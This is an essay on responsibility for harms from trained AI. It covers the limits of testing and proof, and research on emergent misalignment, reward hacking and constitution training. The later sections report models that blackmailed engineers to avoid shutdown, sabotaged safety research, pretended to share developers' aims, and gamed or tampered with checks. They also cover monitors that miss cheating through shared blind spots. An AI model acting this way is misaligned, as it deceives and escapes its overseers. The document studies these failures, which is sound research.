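A defender of Matthias should probably give up most of his examples, because tracing leads to someone who is to blame wherever a maker left out an obvious limit, chose a careless objective or hid a known risk. The defender can then concentrate on cases in which careful people release a system after proper tests, and it causes serious harm of a kind they had no reason to expect. Tracing leads to no earlier fault in these cases. Kiener may find people who owe the victims an explanation, but the truthful explanation will be that those people did nothing wrong.

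The critics say that such a case is simply an accident, like a storm that destroys a house. A defender can reply that nobody released the storm or earned money from it, whereas a company chose to put this system among people who had no say in the matter, and did so because the system would act in ways that its makers had not worked out in advance. It therefore makes sense for the victims to demand that someone answer for the harm. This difference is a good reason to make the company explain itself and pay, but a weaker reason to blame it, because profiting from a risk that one had carefully and reasonably judged to be small is not in itself wrong.

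The defender can also argue that tracing finds some fault, but far less than seems proportionate to the harm. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual enough at fault to deserve a penalty in proportion to the disaster. Trained systems could produce many such cases, in which a dozen people each make a small mistake and the combined harm is enormous.

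The mismatch between a small fault and a terrible result may be the most persuasive form of the responsibility gap, but it has little to do with learning. When a driver glances away for a second and kills a cyclist, we do not usually conclude that no one is to blame for part of the harm. Training might make such cases more common, since one overlooked mistake in a widely used system can affect millions of people at once.

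## What mathematics says about guaranteeing learned behaviour

A carefully tested system can still cause a harm that its developers had no reason to expect. How often this can happen depends on what tests and proofs can establish about software whose weights come from training. Researchers can prove quite a lot about how such software performs on average, but usually very little about what it will do on the next input.

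### Averages and single actions

Suppose a developer proves that a program's error rate falls towards zero the longer it learns, and that the program errs only on decisions number 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number. After T decisions it has made about √T errors, so its error rate is about 1/√T, which is 10% after a hundred decisions and 0.1% after a million. The proof is correct, but the errors never stop, and the millionth decision is one of them. Convergence does not constrain any particular decision, because changing any of the first billion would not alter the limit.

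The standard theory of learning from examples has the same limitation. Its guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" learning, has the form

Pr[L(h) ≤ L(best) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here L(h) is the average loss of the learned rule on new cases, and L(best) is the average loss of the best rule that the developer's formula allows. With enough examples, the developer can make both ε and δ small. But *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that the guarantee covers only the expected loss, so a rule can be badly wrong on rare inputs and still have high accuracy. The guarantee also assumes that the cases the rule is used on come from the same distribution as the training examples.

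*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no theorem can protect each individual without further assumptions. Its example is a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Split conformal prediction can make such ranges correct for 95% of patients. The developer trains any model on some of the data, measures its errors on, say, 99 patients held back from training, and uses the 95th smallest error as the margin on either side of each prediction. This works however bad the model is, though a bad model gives very wide ranges.

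The 95% is an average over all patients. The doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25 if they make up no more than 5% of patients and the ranges are right for everyone else. Earlier researchers had proved that a method that guarantees 95% for each individual, whatever the population is like, must give almost everyone ranges of infinite expected width, unless patients with exactly the same features keep turning up. Barber and colleagues showed that a weaker guarantee hardly helps. The best way to guarantee 95% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients is essentially to aim for 99.5% overall, since 5% of a tenth is 0.5%. More useful guarantees are possible if the developer assumes that similar patients respond similarly, or limits the guarantee to certain groups.

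So Matthias was right that a statistic guarantees nothing about one passenger's wait. But these results hold for any method of predicting from a sample, including a table a doctor worked out by hand, so they don't show that training created the problem.

### How many clean tests are enough

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, it passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

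(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. After 300 tests without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To claim that it's below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the required number rises to about 4.7 million.

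A building with 5,000 elevator calls a day would take 600 days to supply three million cases. Cursor Tab receives 400 million requests a day, so it reaches three million in about eleven minutes. Its developers have plenty of cases, but someone or something has to recognise each failure, and the model's weights change within two hours. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million means 400 failures a day.

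The tests must also match the conditions of actual use. Suppose a self-driving car passes three million tests, of which 3,000 took place in fog. The same formula gives an upper limit of one in a thousand for the failure rate in fog. In a town where a tenth of all driving is in fog, the tests are therefore compatible with an overall failure rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the one in a million calculated from all the tests together. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues more generally that nobody can perfectly characterise the conditions a complex system such as an autonomous car will meet, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

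Careful testing is still useful despite these numbers. The developer can use them to work out how large a risk the tests could have missed, which is relevant to whether releasing the system was reasonable.

### Checking every input, or every answer

A developer can avoid the limits of sampling if there are few enough inputs to try them all. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes doing this for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model accepted sequences of four symbols from a set of 64, giving 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the researchers ran it on every one. This produced a proof about a trained system. Because the researchers also split the inputs into groups and bounded performance on each, the proof covers any mixture of valid inputs the model might receive in use. Trying every input is impractical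 for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, which has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs of length four and even more at the lengths people write.

Another way is to check each answer as it arrives, without proving anything about the model. If you ask a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 and it answers 89 and 97, you can check the answer by multiplying them. The check works no matter how the model found the numbers or how often it is wrong.

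*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) generalises this idea. A person writes a checking program, the verifier, which sends the model questions about its answer and accepts or rejects that answer. The verifier is sound if the probability that it accepts any given wrong answer is at most a small number s, even when the model has unlimited computing power and full access to the verifier's code. This bound holds for every question, unlike an accuracy score, which is an average over many questions. If the verifier accepts 90% of a model's answers and s is 1%, at least 89% of the answers are correct, and the user knows to discard the rejected ones.

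Amit and colleagues also proposed using the verifier's verdict as the reward in training. Developers have since widely adopted this kind of training, which Karpathy described as the main addition of 2025. But the guarantee comes from running the verifier on each answer before you use it, not from the training.

The method works only if someone can define a correct answer and write an efficient check for it. This is easy for factoring and possible for many mathematical proofs, but not for tasks like Matthias's cancer diagnosis, where a developer can only measure average performance.

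### Rice's theorem applies to coders too

Even before programmers began to train software, they could not always prove what their code would do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

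No checker can determine, for every mail filter, whether it would ever flag a message. For any program P, a programmer could write a filter that first runs P, ignores the result, and then flags the message. This filter flags messages if and only if P eventually stops, so a checker that worked on every filter would also reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

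A programmer could write that filter line by line, so Rice's theorem does not by itself distinguish the coder from the creator. The theorem does not even apply to a plain neural network, because each pass through the network is sure to end and there are finitely many possible inputs. In principle, a developer could settle any question about the network's behaviour by trying every input, but there are too many to try in practice. The theorem becomes relevant again when a developer lets a trained agent write and run its own programs, although it strictly concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory.

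The theorem also doesn't stop anyone from proving things about a particular program. A programmer who wants a proof can keep the code simple enough to allow one, whereas a training procedure selects weights that score well, whether or not anyone could prove anything about them. This difference between written and trained software is real, but it's a matter of degree. A large commercial program not designed with proofs in mind may well be closer in this respect to the network than to the two-line mail filter.

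### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that would rewrite itself without relying on luck. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a part that searches for proofs. The designer also gives it axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures success. For example, an axiom might be that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits is 11.

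The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine can build proofs only from axioms and valid rules of inference, so it can't insert a false step. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so a successful proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

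The designer still influences such a machine through the axioms they give it, which determine what counts as an improvement. If told to minimise average waits, the machine could prove that Matthias's elevator should strand the executive. The proof would concern expected utility, so it would leave individual cases as open as the other averages do, though Schmidhuber notes that a designer could choose a worst-case measure instead. If the axioms about the environment are false, a valid proof may recommend a harmful change.

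The machine also has to pass up many good changes because it cannot prove that they would help. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some rewrites would help even though no proof of it exists. A real machine would miss many more, because it would run out of time or memory before finding a proof. For example, it would be very hard to prove, from axioms about the world, that a new file-editing tool will help a coding agent with next month's tasks.

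Practical systems therefore select changes by testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the demand for proof "impractical" and relies on experimental evidence instead. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the same shift in later work such as *Hyperagents*. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates Schmidhuber's ideal by guiding its search with a measure of how productive a whole line of descent is.

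Selecting a program by its test results is subject to the limits of testing, and makes them slightly worse. Suppose each of 80 versions of a program fails in 3% of cases, and the developer gives each a fresh set of 100 tests. Each version has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing every test, so about four of the 80 will probably do so. A developer who keeps one of those and applies the 3/n rule to its results will be too confident, because the version was chosen partly for those results. Testing the chosen version again on new cases corrects this.

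### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

If a developer can't prove that a change is safe, a review by someone else seems a sensible second defence. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, and a reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the author's misses 20% of faults. Then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all changes are faulty and pass review. A reviewer who misses every fault the author missed would pass all the faulty changes, which is 10% of all changes, the same as with no review.

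Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula that covers both cases. Let b(x) be the probability that the author makes a fault in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer would miss it. Then

escape rate = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to fail in the same situations as the author. In the example, it is zero for the independent reviewer. A reviewer who shares the author's blind spots could also miss 20% of faults planted by somebody else, and so do just as well in a trial, but the covariance is then 8%, which raises the escape rate from 2% to 10%. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed escape rate by the rate expected under independence, which gives 5 here and would give 1 for an independent reviewer.

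People also share blind spots. In a well-known experiment, 27 programs written independently by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ghanem suspects that the problem is worse when one language model writes the code and the same model, or a close relative, reviews it. He cites two 2026 preprints in which the experiment was repeated with coding agents, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. But he calls his wider claim about models that build, defend and attack software an untested hypothesis.

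On his account, hiring another company to do the review won't necessarily help, because both companies may license the same model. A person who reads the model's output before looking at the code also stops being independent. Conventional code analysers and formal proofs fail in different ways from language models, so they can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. None of these checks will catch a fault in the specification they all rely on.

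So "we had it reviewed" can be a good or a poor moral excuse. A developer who used the same model twice, and could easily have measured how often it missed its own faults, took a risk greater than 2%.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that once AI agents become autonomous enough, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. They consider people and AI agents who influence each other in a loop, as when a physician corrects a diagnostic model and the model adapts to the corrections. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which have to satisfy four axioms:

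1. Attributability: only those whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
2. Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability that they could have given to the outcome, considering what they knew and did.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

For each AI agent, they multiply the fraction of its behaviour that comes from its own policy by the fraction of its beliefs that its supervisor can't work out. The smallest product in the loop is Λ. They then argue that nobody in the loop can foresee an outcome of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has k members, their shares can therefore add up to at most k(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever

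Λ > 1 − 1/k

and then the shares can't be complete. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In an invented trading firm with Λ = 0.621, the shares could total 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough. If Λ rises to 0.7, the maximum is 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The theorem doesn't apply where people review an AI system's output without the system adapting to them.

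The axioms already assume most of this conclusion. Suppose a driver speeds past a school, knowing that she has a 1% chance of hitting a child, and hits one. The foreseeability axiom limits her share to at most 1%. If nobody else contributed, the other 99% goes unassigned, which violates completeness even though no AI system is involved. The two axioms conflict whenever the people who caused a harm gave it probabilities that add up to less than 1, as in most accidents. The foreseeability axiom is roughly a numerical version of Matthias's premise that people can't be responsible for what they can't predict, so the theorem can't independently support his argument.

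Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom by citing the legal idea that liability should grow with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that differs from the probability that the harm would occur. After the crash, it is practically certain that the driver caused it, even though the crash was unlikely beforehand.

The limit of 1 − Λ is also doubtful. Suppose nobody can predict at all which of two trades an AI agent will choose. An observer should give each trade a probability of 50%, but at full autonomy the formula gives each a maximum of zero, as if both trades were impossible. A related formula in the paper's appendix adds a term for how likely the outcome was to begin with, but the limit used in the theorem leaves this term out.

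They also claim that acceptable shares always exist below the threshold, but to prove it they assume that the foreseen probabilities of everyone involved add up to at least 1, which is not true for the driver. Their simulations of 3,000 random groups agree perfectly with the theorem, but they acknowledge that this confirms only that the model is internally consistent.

One might also reject completeness. Kiener holds that each contributor answers for the whole accident, and courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for all the damage. If two people can each be fully responsible, responsibility has no fixed total to divide between them.

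### A theorem with the opposite result

Under one definition of responsibility, mathematicians can prove that someone is always responsible in some sense. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) instead counts an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Under this definition, there can be gaps where no one is responsible, even when no AI is involved. In many American states, for example, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and then the governor both support it. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent. Neither is responsible under this definition, because the board couldn't have guaranteed his survival when the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor couldn't overrule the board.

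Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, therefore ask who is responsible for the gap. If the board had supported clemency, the governor could have saved the prisoner and would have been responsible for refusing. Because the board could have ensured that somebody was responsible, Jiang and Naumov call it second-order responsible for the death. They prove that when n agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier actions, somebody is always responsible at order n or lower.

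This result also assumes that each agent acts only once, which isn't true when developers keep retraining a model on users' reactions while the users adjust to the model. A similar theorem covers agents who act repeatedly, but the order required can be far higher, and it's hard to see what blame for a fiftieth-order failure would mean. The responsible agent may also be a program, in which case Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility should for now probably pass to its owners and manufacturers.

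## Experiments on how far training choices determine behaviour

Developers who can't guarantee what a trained system will do may still strongly influence its behaviour. Researchers measure that influence by changing one training decision, keeping the rest fixed, and comparing the resulting systems. Some changes work as planned, while others produce behaviour with no obvious connection to the training data.

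### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole the user hadn't asked for. According to Nature Asia's summary of the work, which *Nature* published in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected from its training data. But it also gave misaligned answers (harmful or deceptive ones that its developers would reject) to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. When researchers asked the fine-tuned model for philosophical reflections, it answered that AI should enslave humanity.

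Betley's team called this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one "emergent misalignment". They chose questions likely to bring out such answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the 20% rate does not apply to ordinary use.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code doesn't cause the problem by itself. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this dataset also seemed fine. The same answers had different effects depending on the request, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would have missed the difference.

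Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on the correct answers caused no misalignment, but both kinds of wrong answer did, the subtle ones slightly more. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for wrong answers also caused misalignment.

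To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, became much more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment. Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters during its first stage of training. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

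This resembles what happened to the small spam filter, where correcting one message changed the verdict on another because they shared a weight. The developers chose the insecure code, but the other changes depended on what the model had already learned to associate with it. According to Nature Asia, it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads, so this explanation may be incomplete.

Emergent misalignment is a good example for a defender of Matthias, because developers had little reason to expect this kind of harm. Someone who fine-tuned a model on careless code in 2024 could foresee careless code but hardly advice to rob a bank. Developers can no longer use that excuse now that the results are public. Wang and colleagues also gave developers a possible early warning. When they mixed good and bad data, misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad data reached a point between 25% and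 75%, but the feature was already more active at 5%. However, they knew which misbehaviour to look for, and they admit that an unknown fault would be harder to find.

### Questions that resemble the training data

The harmless result with the teaching requests depended on the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on the same dataset seven times. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers put the questions inside text that resembled the training requests, with phrases about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, so the class wording alone wasn't responsible. The older GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

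Diluting the bad data hid the problem in the same way. GPT-4o models trained on ordinary helpful conversation mixed with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions. But when the researchers asked for answers in a Python template, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes. That model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

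A developer who ran only the standard questions would have approved all these models. Like the self-driving car's tests in clear weather, those questions leave out the conditions in which the fault appears. The researchers found those conditions because they knew what was in the training data, which a deployer that licenses someone else's model usually doesn't. The developer therefore has some ability to predict the fault, which the deployer lacks.

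### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the task. Suppose a program rewards a model for writing code that passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write code that ends the testing program before any test has run, which the reward program counts as a pass.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported training models on programming tasks with loopholes of this kind. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. The researchers then tried a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

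Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with a smaller, open experiment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights anyone can download, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time after 24 training steps. The researchers then measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two staged scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking securities law.

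Models that learned to cheat without permission scored markedly worse than models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. Another group trained with the extra instruction "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models also cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same with and without the instruction. The instruction, which many engineers would treat as background wording, therefore affected the models' other behaviour more than the cheating itself did.

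This remedy is not dependable, however. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculating sentence can itself become a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which made the model behave better when the instruction was absent. Yet even innocent instructions, such as one to be direct and honest, brought out misaligned answers. They mostly trained models on answers written by other models. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, which is closer to Anthropic's method, innocent instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. Repeating the exact training instruction still produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% after training on other models' answers.

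Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could give the permission in advance, to protect a model against somebody else's later training. They generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find faults and trained the model on them first. By ordinary standards this worked. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating.

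When the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned in the runs with the documents than in those without them. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of their four runs being the four worst of the nine would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8%. The documents caused some misalignment before the cheating began, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

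A similar method did work for a different purpose. When the researchers wrote documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association but can't easily replace an old one, such as the one between cheating and being bad. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model therefore can't rely on the model's stated values to predict how fine-tuning will change it.

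### Training on written principles

Some developers write down how they want a model to behave and then train it to follow the text. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, while the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

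| Further training | Average rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text with such explanations | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, in a tenth as much text as the 10,000 examples | about 1% |
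| The same kind of advice without a final rewriting | 19% |

Showing the model the right action thousands of times helped surprisingly little, but adding the reasons helped a lot. The advice is the most interesting case because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so the training is quite unlike the test. In the final rewriting, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, which reduced the rate from 19% to about 1%. This suggests that the constitution had a large effect, though careful revision without it might also have helped.

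The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. The blackmail rate in these scenarios fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had applied a general lesson to a new situation, as the developers hoped. But the model still follows the constitution imperfectly, since blackmail plainly violates it. Kutasov and colleagues expect more documents to reduce the rate further.

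They found that these improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of similar early training often disappeared. The results may differ because the later training differed, and a developer would be unwise to assume without checking that either result applies to a new model.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. This success was misleading, because the model still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. The training had changed the measured behaviour but made the test less useful for finding other faults. The assistant's name also affected its behaviour. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse under randomly chosen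 names than as Claude. Deployers often rename an assistant, and few would think of this as a safety decision.

### How closely models follow the documents

Outside researchers can compare a finished model with the company's written guidelines for its behaviour, though they can't repeat the training. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this for 16 models in *SpecEval*. They split three companies' guidelines into separate statements, wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, and asked a language model whether each answer complied. With each company's own model as judge, Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%.

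The figures don't support a ranking, because the companies wrote different rules and the Google document was a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. The researchers also selected prompts that ranged from poor tests of a rule to demanding ones, so the figures don't show how often users encounter violations. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

Some of the failures came from how the documents were written. The Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution, has a rule that tells a model to help prevent imminent harm by giving a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models instead explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down. These models broke the rule as written but served its purpose, since a person who wanted to prevent harm would surely prefer the CPR instructions. Training that rewarded strict compliance could make models less useful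 in an emergency.

OpenAI has since published its own tests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and say that the company keeps adjusting its systems to follow it more closely. An unofficial copy of the instructions for running the tests, *model spec evals*, includes a sample run on GPT-4o mini, a small and outdated model. GPT-5 acted as the judge and found that GPT-4o mini complied in 62.2% of cases overall, but in only 39.3% of those about doing its best work.

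These audits measure how well a model's behaviour matches a document, but not how much training on that document contributed to the match. Ahmed and colleagues found that Anthropic's models also did well on OpenAI's rules, which suggests that companies want many of the same things or train in similar ways. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* therefore distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about how developers made them, and finds significant gaps in both.

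Written principles make a developer easier to hold accountable, because critics can point to a published rule and ask why the model broke it. They did this when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. With the trained spam filter, critics had no published rule to cite and could say only that blocking the clinic seemed wrong.

### What counts as a repair

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse by the usual measures. Wang and colleagues further trained their insecure-code GPT-4o model on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

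Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, then tested the model with both plain questions and the Python template. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the template, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. That is still low, and secure code might have removed the remaining misalignment, but a developer who tested only with plain questions would have believed the repair was complete.

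In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known alignment failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, inventing facts and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, with about half an hour of training per attempt.

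For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks would score 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of about 0.57. If it made no progress on one of them, it would score zero.

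A method also had to preserve the model's ability to answer general knowledge questions, solve mathematical problems and follow instructions. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for the repaired model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original's. This allows a fair amount of damage. On a 500-question test where the original model scored 60%, a repaired model that scored 52% would pass.

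For each of the ten failures, the agents' leading method improved on the untrained model even in a test the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements also showed up in longer simulated conversations and in larger models. However, for the tendency to give in to users, runs with the full set-up closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, so more than two-thirds remained.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the ideas covered. But the people submitted one attempt each and couldn't revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tries, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair, but think it shows that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

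In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best result was 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This result took only about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, while the released model had to meet many other requirements.

The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden method. None of the final repairs depended on cheating. The operating system kept the hidden test out of the agents' reach, which is a stronger barrier than an instruction not to look. But the monitor that checked for cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed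 some cases because of the shared blind spots Ghanem describes.

Developers have probably gained some ability to correct faults here, at least those that somebody has already learned to measure. People chose the failures and the tests, and the agents could work only on failures that had a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research whose results are hard to judge, such as an overall argument that the next model is safe. An automated programme could produce a compelling argument with systematic errors that neither people nor agents would notice. The developers would then release the model with more confidence than they had before the repair.

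### A program that keeps its own improvements

Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine, their coding agent that rewrites its own code, with two restricted versions to find out which parts of the design mattered. The full design outperformed both. In the first restricted version, the original agent wrote every change, so the agent making the changes never got better at it, and progress slowed after the early rounds. In the second, the machine always built on its latest working version instead of choosing from an archive of earlier ones, and one bad change made the next improvement harder.

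The improvements carried over to a different language model and a different benchmark. The researchers had developed the best agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, a separate benchmark in several programming languages, the original agent solved 14.2% of the problems and the improved one 28.9%.

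The path to this result was unpredictable. Two of the versions leading to the best agent scored lower than the versions before them. A cautious reviewer who rejected every change that lowered the score would have ended that line of development. The archive let the researchers accept temporary drops in score without committing to the lower-scoring versions.

The researchers had more trouble steering the machine than undoing its changes. In a preliminary side experiment, they asked it to reduce hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. The machine partly gamed this objective by interfering with how hallucinations were detected, which raised its score without fixing the problem. This is reward hacking by a program that can edit more than its answers. A developer can put the checker beyond the program's reach, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden test, but that doesn't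 help if the checker measures the wrong thing.

Some self-modifying agents are harder to trace. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while running. Developers can return to an earlier version only if they deliberately saved it.

### Agents that drift as they learn

An agent can also change without editing its code or weights, by saving notes about past tasks, as in Karpathy's proposal.

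*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested such agents on simulated household tasks and on websites. The agents saved experiences only from harmless tasks. In the household simulation, the researchers measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions after every 20 updates. The rate rose sharply at the start and stayed high, and no agent returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 updates, safety declined further. A person reading the saved experiences might well have found nothing wrong with any of them, since they all came from harmless tasks.

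*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers three hypotheses about the causes. Safety training may be shallow enough for later experience to undo it, agents may trust their own past experience too readily, and repeated practice at finishing tasks may make them pursue goals more strongly and with less caution. The third would explain why harmless experience is enough to make an agent less safe, because a record of successful tasks contains many examples of completing tasks and few of rightly refusing them.

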